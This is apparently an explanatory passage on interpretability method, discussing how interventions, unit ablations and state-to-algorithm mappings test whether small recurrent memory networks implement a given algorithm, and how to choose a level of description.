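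Under this rule, almost any description looks adequate if the chosen behaviour is narrow. For example, "It reports the sign of the last pulse" fits the leaky one-unit network, but only while delays are short. A description should therefore also make correct predictions about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can match pairs of shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm for comparing pairs, they should also be able to match arrows pointing up or down. If they can't, the original explanation was too broad.

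Interventions can also test a description. To test the claim that a network has an internal variable for the stored bit, we can run the network once with a last pulse of +1 and once with −1, copy part of the state from the second run into the first, and see whether the output changes sign. In the vanilla copying network, copying unit 1 is enough to change the sign. In the shared network, copying a single unit fails because the other three pull it back to 0.74 in one step. Copying three units works, so both networks have the variable, but in different places.

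A single intervention can mislead us about which units matter. Removing any one unit from the shared network leaves the memory intact, but removing two leaves the others with the rule tanh(h), whose only fixed point is zero, so the memory decays. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem in zebra finches, where silencing a song region stops the singing immediately but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. They recommend stating which operation a component performs and deriving what should and should not change when we disturb it.

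Such tests can also show what a geometric summary leaves out. In Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity memory networks, the activity seemed to occupy only a few directions, although the recurrent weights used many. A summary that kept only the directions of greatest variance would have discarded the low-variance ones, which can affect the output, as they do in Qian and Pehlevan's models of mouse motor cortex.

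Agreement between networks is a reason to choose a level of description only if the networks could have differed at that level. Any set of networks will agree if the description is coarse enough. All the flip-flop networks in the 2019 study remember the last pulses, for instance, because the researchers trained them to do so.

To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers map its hidden states to the algorithm's variables and check that interventions on both have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm that produces the same outputs. In their experiments with flexible maps, interventions on an algorithm for a grammatical task and on randomly initialized language models had matching effects 100% of the time.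 They could also map the algorithm onto small trained models that could not do the task.

Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this explains much. They argue that a good explanation uses variables that fit how the network works, so that it also predicts the response to new inputs. A common way to ensure this is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. But allowing only linear maps can exclude real solutions. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, a code that linear maps cannot separate. So no one kind of map is right for every network. Applying the same map to untrained networks and to networks that fail the task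 is a useful check.

Hu and colleagues propose treating the level of description as a hypothesis. After finding an explanation at one level, they suggest testing whether a neighbouring level explains the behaviour better and looking for what stays the same across training runs. In sparse autoencoders, for example, individual features can change between training runs while the subspace they occupy stays much the same, which suggests describing the subspace instead. For a GRU that stores a bit, we might start with its two attractors, test whether a steady push erases the memory, and then remove units one at a time and in pairs. If predictions based on the attractors fail, we need a finer description only of the part where they fail.
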